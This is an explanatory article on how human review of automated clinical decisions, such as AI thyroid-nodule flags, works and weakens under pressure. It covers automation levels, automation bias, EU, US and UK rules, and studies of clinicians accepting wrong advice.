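# Human oversight of automated clinical decisions and how it weakens under operational pressure

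## What an automated clinical decision is and what the human reviewer does

Hospitals, clinics and health insurers use software to read scans, estimate risks, raise alerts, draft documents and recommend whether a health plan should pay for care. An automated clinical decision is an output of this software that settles, or in practice largely settles, a question about one patient's diagnosis, treatment or entitlement to care. A qualified person, the reviewer, usually must accept, change or reject the output before or after it takes effect, often because a regulator requires or recommends this review. Human oversight is a broader term for a person's duty and practical ability to understand, check, reject or stop an automated system.

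*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a routine case. An endocrinologist finds a nodule on a patient's thyroid ultrasound and judges it to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious for cancer.

If the endocrinologist accepts the output, the patient will probably have a biopsy, in which a clinician draws cells from the nodule through a fine needle, and perhaps further treatment. If the nodule is a harmless cyst, these procedures are unnecessary and some can cause injury. Even a correct flag may not benefit the patient. Most thyroid nodules are benign and many thyroid cancers are indolent, meaning that they progress slowly if at all, according to ENT & Audiology News's account of a 2026 British consensus statement. Clinicians therefore try to identify the minority that need treatment without treating the rest.

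To override the tool, the endocrinologist has to document the disagreement, reassure the patient and justify forgoing the biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, the cancer goes untreated for longer and the clinician may be liable for the delay. Overriding takes the clinician some effort every time and occasionally leads to a lawsuit, while a needless biopsy mostly burdens the patient. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude from such cases that patients cannot rely on clinician review as a failsafe.

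Software and clinicians can disagree even when the software isn't defective. Clinicians commonly grade nodules with TI-RADS, which scores ultrasound features and uses the total to advise on biopsy or follow-up. In *Agreement, Calibration, and Exploratory Performance of AI-Based Ultrasound in Thyroid Nodule Assessment*, software and human readers agreed well on a nodule's size but differed on its brightness and margins, and small differences in these features can move a nodule into another risk category. In the trial *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (2025), 20 participants, from medical students to experienced physicians, scanned the same five patients (four with benign nodules, one with a malignant one) on machines equipped with a diagnostic program, S-Detect.

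### From informing to acting alone

The thyroid tool only raises a flag. Other software does more, and the terms usually used to describe how much more come from engineering. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes the type of automation from its level. The type is the stage of work that the machine takes over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying out the action. The level is how much of that stage the machine takes over.

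*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) lists the ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upward it acts first. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, does so on request at level 8, and selects what to tell them at level 9. At level 10 it leaves the human out altogether.

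Medicine has examples along most of this range. Software that only informs supplies a finding and leaves the treatment decision to the clinician. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that analyses head CT scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. The tool automates much of the analysis but none of the choice of treatment, so describing its level of automation with a single number would be misleading.

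Software that suggests also names the next step. Some thyroid programs do this, which places them at level 4. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in thyroid ultrasound*, they rate the nodule and then give standard advice on biopsy, follow-up intervals and referral to surgery, and a licensed clinician has to confirm that advice. Software that informs or suggests is clinical decision support; it gives clinicians patient-specific information, alerts or recommendations but leaves the formal decision to them.

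An AI-written radiology report that enters the record once the radiologist has corrected and signed it sits at level 5. A prescribing system that ends an antibiotic order on a fixed day unless the doctor renews it sits at level 6. This system needs only a timer, not machine learning, but it changes the reviewer's role considerably because doing nothing now counts as consent. Automated insulin delivery is a familiar example of software that acts alone. It reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the background flow of an insulin pump day and night. Nobody approves the individual adjustments, and a clinician who reviews the treatment looks back over many of them at once.

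A product can move along the range without any change to its model. If a hospital let the software automatically reorder the reading queue by the haemorrhage score from the CT example, people would have little role left in the triage.

### The formal decision and the effective decision

Cummings observes that the scale's ten levels mainly concern who has the authority to make the final decision. This is the formal decision, which is recorded under someone's name. The scale is a poor guide to the effective decision, which is whatever determined what happened to the patient.

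Clinicians tend to be clear about who is responsible for a decision. A participant in the cancer-care interviews of *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* said that a wrong interpretation is "always on the radiologist, not on the AI". A doctor in the British study *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* signed the treatment orders but was less sure how much of the blame for bad AI advice should go to the developers.

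A case from general practice is less clear. One of the London doctors in *Implementation challenges of artificial intelligence (AI) in primary care* had used C the Signs, a program that estimates from symptoms and risk factors which cancers a patient might have. The doctor first thought the program had taken the responsibility away, then realised there was still a duty to act on the output, and wondered whether a mention of ovarian cancer now called for the blood test and the ultrasound. Formally, the program had only offered information, but if the doctor orders the tests because ovarian cancer is on the list, the program's output has determined the care.

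Decision support can gradually become automated decision-making without any document showing the change. Suppose that in a clinic's first month with the thyroid tool, its endocrinologist grades every nodule before looking at the flag, but a year later looks at the flag first and grades to match. The software, the signature and the written procedure are the same, so on paper the clinic is still at level 4. In effect it has moved to something like level 7, where the clinician learns of a decision and signs it. Parasuraman and colleagues made the general point that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

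Agreement between clinician and tool does not prove that the clinician is deferring to it, because a careful clinician with a good tool will also agree with it most of the time. Distinguishing deference from careful review requires evidence of what the clinician would have done had the output been different. That evidence must come from either cases with a known error in the output or a record of the clinician's judgment from before the flag appeared, and a signed report contains neither.

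### Four outcomes of a review

The flag on the nodule is right or wrong, and the endocrinologist accepts or overrides it.

| | Clinician accepts the flag | Clinician overrides the flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Nodule is malignant (flag right)** | Biopsy leads to a diagnosis | Diagnosis comes late |
| **Nodule is benign (flag wrong)** | Patient has a needless biopsy | Patient avoids the biopsy |

An override is any rejection or dismissal of an automated output, justified or not. Both entries in the right-hand column are overrides, one harmful and one helpful, so a hospital cannot tell from its override rate alone whether its clinicians override a tool well.

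A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, in this case by doing the needless biopsy. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, the tool doesn't flag a malignant nodule, and an endocrinologist who would have looked twice without the tool moves on. The table has no cell for this error because it covers only nodules that the tool flagged. The late diagnosis at the top right is not an omission error, because the tool flagged the nodule and the clinician dismissed the flag.

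The outcomes also differ in how much people learn from them. Accepting a flag leads to a biopsy, which usually shows whether the flag was right. Overriding it cancels that biopsy, so people may not find out whether the override was right until years later, if ever. When a needless biopsy comes back benign, people can easily see it as prudent and never count it as an error.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. The term describes how the clinician reached the decision, regardless of whether it was correct. An endocrinologist who stops examining nodules and follows the tool's flag will be right whenever the tool is right, and in those cases the bias does no visible harm.

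The temptation depends partly on how much time and effort it takes to check an output independently. Looking at the nodule again takes little of either, while comparing earlier scans or fetching a colleague takes more. The strongest available check is the biopsy, the procedure the clinician hoped to spare the patient. Checking a flagged drug interaction against a reference book is easy by comparison.

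A review is nominal when the record shows that it took place but the reviewer skipped the check. For example, the endocrinologist ticks a box to confirm that a clinician has assessed the flag, without looking at the nodule again. Any of the four outcomes can follow, and the ticked box looks the same in each. Abulibdeh and colleagues write in a *Lancet* viewpoint that review by a human in the loop "often collapses into superficial reviews and cursory approvals" (excerpted by the health-information forum HIFA in *Who's really in the loop?*, 2026).

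### Conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A reviewer who can only watch lacks it, as does one who has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a chance to give input that the workplace disregards by default. If the ultrasound software sent a biopsy referral as soon as a flag appeared, and nobody acted on the endocrinologist's later disagreement, the "disagree" button would be a pseudo-option. An option that is merely unattractive still counts as real. Staff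 who find the official route too slow may use a workaround, a departure from the prescribed procedure that lets them finish a task the procedure blocks or slows.

The endocrinologist can also intervene only in the current patient's care. Gaube and colleagues assign broader oversight to a clinical safety officer, who watches for a decline in the tool's performance across many patients, or a governance committee, which restricts its use to certain groups.

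Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how one can intervene and what would follow. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer care, notes that a clinician with final authority may still not know the model's uncertainty, the context of its training, its performance in subgroups of patients or the reasons for its recommendation. An endocrinologist without this information can check the flag only against their own independent reading of the image. Deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after relying on automation for it, can weaken even that reading. A person who has already seen the output also tends to notice the evidence that fits it. Cognitive forcing tries to prevent this by making the reviewer reason independently, for instance by having them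 record a judgment before the output appears.

Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues mention that it can be weakened by severe lack of sleep or by a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Alert fatigue, a decline in appropriate responses after seeing many alerts, arguably weakens self-control too, though it also affects what the reviewer notices.

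The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the reviewer wants to reduce risk while giving due weight to other interests. Malice, low motivation or a conflict of roles would violate it. The endocrinologist both uses the tool and oversees it, and has patients waiting. Sterz and colleagues add that people who must file a report after each override, and who doubt they could explain themselves well, may let the output stand.

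This last problem may not lie in the reviewer's intentions. The endocrinologist may want the right thing for the patient and still face burdens the hospital has imposed on doing it. Gaube and colleagues, who build on the same four conditions, treat an intervention's effort, economic cost and harm to reputation as part of whether it is feasible. That classification seems better, because a hospital can shorten a form more easily than it can improve a clinician's motives. Duke Health's *Comment: Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a clinical proposal that takes a similar approach. In it, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen list time to assess the system's outputs as a separate condition, alongside knowledge of the system, authority to challenge its outputs and the practical ability to intervene. Sterz and colleagues count time pressure among the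 factors that reduce causal power and epistemic access.

The four conditions do not set a threshold for effective oversight. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" open because different settings require different amounts of knowledge and power. Their paper is conceptual, and they say that considerable empirical research is needed to establish how some of the factors affect the four conditions.

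Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as the combination of causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On this view, a radiologist who signs a report without the knowledge needed to judge it has made the formal decision but is not morally responsible for failing to catch the error. The participant who held the radiologist responsible for every misreading would presumably disagree. Sterz and colleagues do not offer their definition as a legal one, because legal definitions vary between areas of law and between legal systems.

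## What laws and regulators require of the human reviewer

Several laws apply when an endocrinologist reviews an automated thyroid flag, but most place their duties on someone else. In the European Union, an AI law covers the software company and the clinic, a device law covers the manufacturer, and a data-protection law gives rights to the patient. Under the main federal rule in the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether the clinician can check its recommendations. These laws differ in who must act, what the reviewer must be able to do, and whether anyone must show that the review works.

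### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, reserves its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Medical software usually falls into this class because of device law. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. Annex III of the Act lists other high-risk uses, including triaging emergency patients, judging whether people are eligible for public healthcare services, and pricing health insurance. The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. For the thyroid tool, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the clinic.

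Article 14 applies to the provider. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

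- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for effective oversight, which concern the reviewer's knowledge of the system, power over it, self-control and intentions. Most of the list covers the first two, with little on self-control and nothing on intentions. The item on automation bias is the weakest because it covers only awareness, and a reviewer who understands automation bias can still accept a wrong flag. A warning in the manual might satisfy that item on its own, but a provider that did nothing more would struggle to argue that people could oversee its product effectively.

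Article 13 supplies part of the knowledge by requiring the instructions for use to give the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. Clinicians often lack this information. However, the instructions go to the deployer, so the endocrinologist benefits only if the clinic passes them on in a form that someone can use between patients.

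Article 26 applies to deployers, such as hospitals. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the instructions for use and monitor the system's operation. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

Neither article sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of outputs per reviewer. The closest requirement is "necessary support", which a lawyer could argue includes protected time. But Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. A hospital that gave one trained and authorised radiologist four hundred flags a day could therefore argue that it had complied. That argument would be much weaker if the provider's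 instructions stated a maximum workload, since the hospital has to follow those instructions.

The provider must produce some evidence that oversight works. Article 9 requires it to test the system before sale against predefined metrics, and the tests must ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements, including effective oversight. The Act doesn't specify a metric for this, so one provider might test whether users can find the override button, while another might test whether they notice errors planted among correct outputs. Only the second test measures whether review protects patients. After the sale, the hospital must monitor the system, but Article 26 doesn't require it to measure how often its reviewers catch a wrong output.

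For some Annex III systems, Article 27 also requires an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before first use. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and insurers that use AI to price health cover must describe in this assessment how they will implement human oversight. The requirement does not apply to a scan-reading program that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

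The Act has one rule about checking individual outputs, and it covers remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, but not diagnoses. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. Legislators can drop this check for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

### Dates, exemptions and the Medical Device Regulation

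Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in medical devices and other regulated products. An emergency triage system can therefore come under the oversight rules eight months before a program that reads CT scans.

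Many products will be exempt for longer. The rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a scan reader before 2 August 2028 can keep selling the same type and model, unchanged, without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so a hospital using that scan reader would have no duties under Article 26 either. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design is unchanged, so it matters whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

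The amendment also lets the European Commission limit some requirements for medical devices where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. It may limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so a manufacturer might meet its oversight duties through device law, while the hospital would still have to assign competent people and support them.

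A related duty, on staff "AI literacy" (the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way), is already in force. The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support its development.

Until August 2028, the main EU product law for the thyroid tool is the Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745. It has no article on human oversight. It requires the manufacturer to support its claims with clinical evidence, reduce the risk of use error and keep collecting data after sale. In doing so, the manufacturer must consider the intended users' training and working environment, which in principle already includes the time pressure of a crowded clinic. The regulation doesn't require the clinic to appoint a reviewer or give the endocrinologist time to look at the nodule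 again.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A hospital might expect to avoid Article 22 by having a doctor sign off at the end.

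The EU Court of Justice made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said its customers made the decisions.

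The Court of Justice set three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the effect was significant too. The Court of Justice concluded that the company calculating a score is already making an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on that score.

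The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it generally wouldn't know it. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

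The same test can be applied to a clinical risk score. Suppose a company uses patients' records to score how much each of them would gain from a rehabilitation programme, and a hospital physician then decides whom to admit. The company produces the score automatically, and losing a place in the programme plausibly affects a patient significantly, so whether the score counts as the decision depends on how strongly the physician draws on it. The case would look much like SCHUFA's if the hospital turned away 97 of every 100 low-scoring patients, but it would be hard to call the score the decision if the physician examined those patients and admitted 40 of them. The court named no percentage, and Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, emphasises that the ruling depended on the German court's factual finding about what lenders did.

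A high refusal rate does not prove that the physician defers to the score, just as agreement with the thyroid tool does not prove deference. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice relied on the German court's finding that low scores led to refusals, and did not ask what the banks would have decided without the scores. A hospital could rebut the comparison with SCHUFA by producing judgments that its physicians recorded before seeing the score.

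The judgment also concerns a company that calculates a score, a business that makes a decision and a person affected by the decision. If the hospital calculates the score itself, there is no separate company that could avoid explaining it, and the issue is whether the physician takes a real part in the decision. Joint guidelines that European data-protection authorities revised in 2018 require more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

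If the score counts as the decision, Article 22 forbids basing it on health data, even where an exception applies, unless the patient has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards. Where the decision rests on a contract or on consent, the patient can also demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome. That intervention comes after the automated decision and only if the patient asks for it.

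SCHUFA gives legal weight to the difference between the formal decision and the effective one. A court applying it looks at what people did with the output, not whether their review made anyone safer. A regulator applying Article 14 of the AI Act would mostly examine a product and its documents.

### The US exclusion for software that clinicians can check

The US rule has a different purpose. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency explains its interpretation in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software qualifies for the exclusion only if it meets all four statutory criteria:

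1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
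4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that its maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them in deciding about an individual patient.

Like any software that reads scans, the thyroid tool fails the image criterion. The exclusion can apply to tools that work from the written record, but the independent-review criterion is the hardest for them to meet. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the inputs and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output for each patient show relevant facts and gaps, such as a missing test result.

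In one of FDA's examples, a program that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease passes the agency's test if it identifies the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match them and flags missing information. In another, a program that ranks depression treatments fails because it does not provide the full reports of the clinical studies behind the ranking or identify the studies that best match the patient. It fails even though its use is not urgent and it names its inputs.

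The criterion concerns what the maker intends and discloses, and it does not require anyone to review the recommendations. A physician could accept every recommendation from the kidney program without opening the guidelines, and the program would remain outside device regulation. FDA adds that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion. Its guidance is non-binding except where it cites a statute or regulation.

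### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA issued revised guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace the version of 28 September 2022, and reissued it with a correction on 29 January. The main relaxation is for software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. FDA still holds that software giving a specific diagnostic or treatment output fails the recommendation criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA now intends not to enforce the device requirements, a policy known as enforcement discretion.

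Lawyers and consultants describe this step differently. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* says FDA more explicitly permits single recommendations. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* is more cautious and closer to FDA's wording. It notes that FDA's enforcement policy may change and that the agency did not say software that gives a single recommendation satisfies the criterion. A commentary in the National Law Review adds that FDA did not explain how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one.

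The change from a list of options to a single answer matters because the reviewer is no longer shown that there are alternatives to compare, and is invited to simply accept or reject the answer. On the ten-level scale of automation, this is a move from level 3 to level 4. FDA's examples repeatedly specify that a professional should review, revise and finalise the output, but the agency doesn't ask for evidence that professionals do.

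Readings of the 2026 guidance differ most on time-critical use. The 2022 version discussed urgency and automation bias under the recommendation criterion, and in 2026 FDA moved both to the independent-review criterion, as Greenberg Traurig also reports. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* concludes instead that FDA walked back both factors and so widened the ways professionals can use software that is not a device. But software has to meet all four criteria, so the move does not make it easier for urgent uses to qualify. FDA states that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the independent-review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to check the basis of the recommendation.

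The reissue does not change this. The National Law Review commentary noticed that the 6 January text still contained a passage treating time-critical use as a failure of the recommendation criterion. FDA's 29 January revision note describes a minor correction that deleted a reference to time-critical decision-making to match the earlier update, probably that same passage. The corrected text still classes an alarm for stroke or sepsis as a device. Similarly, FDA offers enforcement discretion to a program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from a few ordinary measurements, but not to one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

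Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. The guidance's text supports these readings on urgency and automation bias, but the practical change is larger for single recommendations, because in 2022 FDA treated even a risk score for a specific disease as failing the recommendation criterion.

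FDA's account of automation bias covers errors of both commission and omission. Citing a 2004 conference paper by Cummings, the agency reasons that the bias grows in urgent situations because the user has no time to weigh other information. Regulators rarely admit so directly that review under time pressure may fail, but FDA's reasoning applies only to urgency that comes from the patient's condition. In its examples of acceptable software, FDA assumes that the intended professional will have "sufficient time and training". A physician with thirty patients waiting may have no more time for the kidney program's guidelines than for a sepsis alarm, but that would not change the program's legal status.

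Software that fails a criterion is a device, and FDA can require its maker to obtain clearance or approval before sale. FDA has authorised a few such devices to reach a result without a human reviewer. Separate laws govern how insurers use algorithms to refuse care.

### WHO guidance and the UK position

The World Health Organization (WHO) can advise hospitals and manufacturers but cannot bind them. Its 2021 guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, recommends that people remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. It also promotes "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians evaluate a system during its development and use, with points of human supervision along the way. WHO's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can process text, images and other data, warns that clinicians may overlook errors they would otherwise have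 found or improperly leave difficult choices to the model.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, clinical AI that counts as a medical device comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which contain no general duty of human oversight. In 2025 the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. In England, the clinical-safety standard DCB0160 requires NHS organisations that deploy health software to appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards, which could include automation bias.

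UK data-protection law now addresses nominal review more directly than the GDPR does. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, produced the decision. Parliament loosened the restrictions on many automated decisions but kept tighter limits on those that use health data. The SCHUFA judgment does not bind UK courts because it came after the UK left the EU, but a court deciding whether a physician's involvement was meaningful might consider similar facts.

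### Presence and effectiveness compared

In the table below, a rule requires presence if a person must take part in the process. It requires effectiveness if someone must ensure that the review can catch errors or show that it does.

| Rule | Who must act | Must a reviewer be present? | Must the review be effective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 14** (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider | The design must make oversight possible | Yes, as a design requirement that the provider tests before sale, with no set metric |
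| **EU AI Act, Article 26** (same dates) | Hospital or other deployer | Yes | In part: reviewers need competence, training, authority and support, but nobody has to measure their results |
| **EU Medical Device Regulation** | Manufacturer | No | No, though the manufacturer must reduce use error |
| **GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA** | Hospital, and any company whose score determines the outcome | Only to stay outside the prohibition, or at the patient's request under some exceptions | The person must genuinely influence the decision, but need not improve its accuracy |
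| **US exclusion for decision support** | Software developer | No | No: the professional must be able to check the basis, and usability testing is necessary only in some cases |
| **WHO guidance** (not binding) | Governments, developers and health services | Recommended | Recommended |
| **UK data-protection law** | Organisation taking the decision | Only to stay outside the rules on automated decisions, or at the patient's request | Involvement must be meaningful, but need not improve accuracy |

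## How clinicians come to accept wrong advice

Suppose the thyroid tool has flagged a benign cyst as suspicious before the endocrinologist opens the scan, and the endocrinologist orders the biopsy. The usual explanation has four steps. The endocrinologist's own reading starts from "suspicious", an effect psychologists call anchoring. The endocrinologist then looks for features that would account for the flag and stops looking sooner than they otherwise would. Checking further would also take longer than agreeing. If the cyst still looks harmless, they remember the manufacturer's advertised accuracy and conclude that the software has probably detected something they missed.

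Each step is plausible, but most experiments record only the clinician's final answer. A difference between answers given with and without wrong advice shows that the advice changed the answers, but not how. Of these steps, researchers have come closest to measuring the narrowed search, by tracking where people look. The evidence on anchoring and the effort of checking is indirect, and the idea that a system's stated accuracy makes clinicians doubt themselves is mostly inference.

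### Anchoring on the output

Much of the early work used electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, because ECG machines have long printed an automatic interpretation on the tracing. In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) had residents (doctors in training) read ECGs with and without this interpretation. When the interpretation was wrong, residents gave the same wrong reading 68% of the time if they could see it and 35% of the time if they could not. Residents would therefore have made about half of these mistakes without the machine. Overall, they still did better with the interpretation, identifying 55% of findings correctly compared with 49% without it.

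Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, found an effect that anchoring does not explain well. A wrong computer interpretation did not change how residents read the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those who did not see it. Among residents who read the ECG as showing ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, the figures were 54% and 25%.

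The printout seems to have made the residents more willing to act on a reading they would have reached anyway. If it had set their first impression, their readings should have shifted too, and they did not. The study used a single ECG, so the result may apply only to that case. But it suggests that researchers who ask clinicians only for a diagnosis can miss some of the harm.

An experimenter could isolate anchoring by showing every clinician the same system output and varying only whether they commit to their own reading first. Final answers alone don't show whether a clinician was anchored from the start or reached their own reading and later abandoned it for the system's.

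### The narrowed search

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues argued in work on aviation that automated cues make people less likely to look for other diagnostic information. *Black Box Warning* applies their argument to doctors who consult large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) compared how well readers detected breast cancer with and without software that marks suspicious areas. Twenty readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with the software, and nineteen others examined the same films without it. The researchers chose an unusually large share of cancers on which the software had made errors. Readers with the software caught a smaller share of the cancers, and the gap was widest where the software had failed to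 prompt them correctly. Many of the misses were omission errors. The two groups consisted of different people, which could account for some of the gap.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts while the researchers tracked their eye movements. Sánchez (2026) reports the results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked without it, but only 39% when they worked with it. Their gaze changed only when the prompts were incorrect. This is the closest to a direct measurement of how readers search, although a change in gaze could mean that they looked less or looked in the wrong place. Sánchez treats the finding as a signal that needs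 confirmation, because the study was small and its test set deliberately contained many errors.

A missing prompt may mislead clinicians more easily than a wrong one because it gives them nothing to check. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) notes that the tendency to accept wrong advice is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

### The cost of checking

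Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, systematically reviewed early research from health care and other fields. Most studies found that decision support improved performance overall. But when they pooled four health-care studies, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. This increase is relative, so a clinician who would make 20 errors in 100 cases without advice would make about 25 with wrong advice.

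In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review of 40 studies, six of them in health care, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias even in people doing a single task, typically diagnosis, when the output was hard to verify. Automation researchers had mostly seen the bias as a problem of juggling several tasks at once, as pilots do. Lyell and Coiera's explanation was that checking can itself be so demanding that people skip it, but this rests on comparing studies that also differed in many other ways.

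Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated system that gave them correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. Incorrect support led the students both to miss prescribing errors and to act on false alarms, but making the scenarios more complex or interrupting the students did not change the size of the bias. This is evidence against the simple theory that any extra mental load makes people defer more. It is weaker evidence against the claim that people defer more when advice is hard to verify, because a complex prescription does not necessarily come with an alert that is hard to check.

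Explanations may do little to stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice, even though they should make the advice easier to check. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested their effect on 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians judged written cases of acute respiratory failure, some with predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model favoured heart failure whenever the patient had a high body mass index. Clinicians were 73% accurate without AI. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points with a biased model and by 9.1 points when the model also showed which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced it. The difference between these two results was too small to rule out chance.

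A highlighted X-ray shows the clinician which areas influenced the model's output. The clinician still has to work out whether that output is correct, which takes more effort. Sánchez adds that a persuasive explanation may increase clinicians' trust without making them better at distinguishing correct outputs from wrong ones.

### Whether clinicians doubt themselves

Clinicians sometimes abandon a correct answer. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in a patient-safety magazine, puts the rate at 6% to 11% in health-care studies. It also describes a case in which a pharmacy worker entered diltiazem, a heart drug, in place of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. A nurse noticed that the display on the drug-dispensing cabinet did not match a handwritten entry on the patient's medication record, but trusted the display. A narrowed search cannot explain why the nurse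 trusted it, because the nurse had already found evidence of an error.

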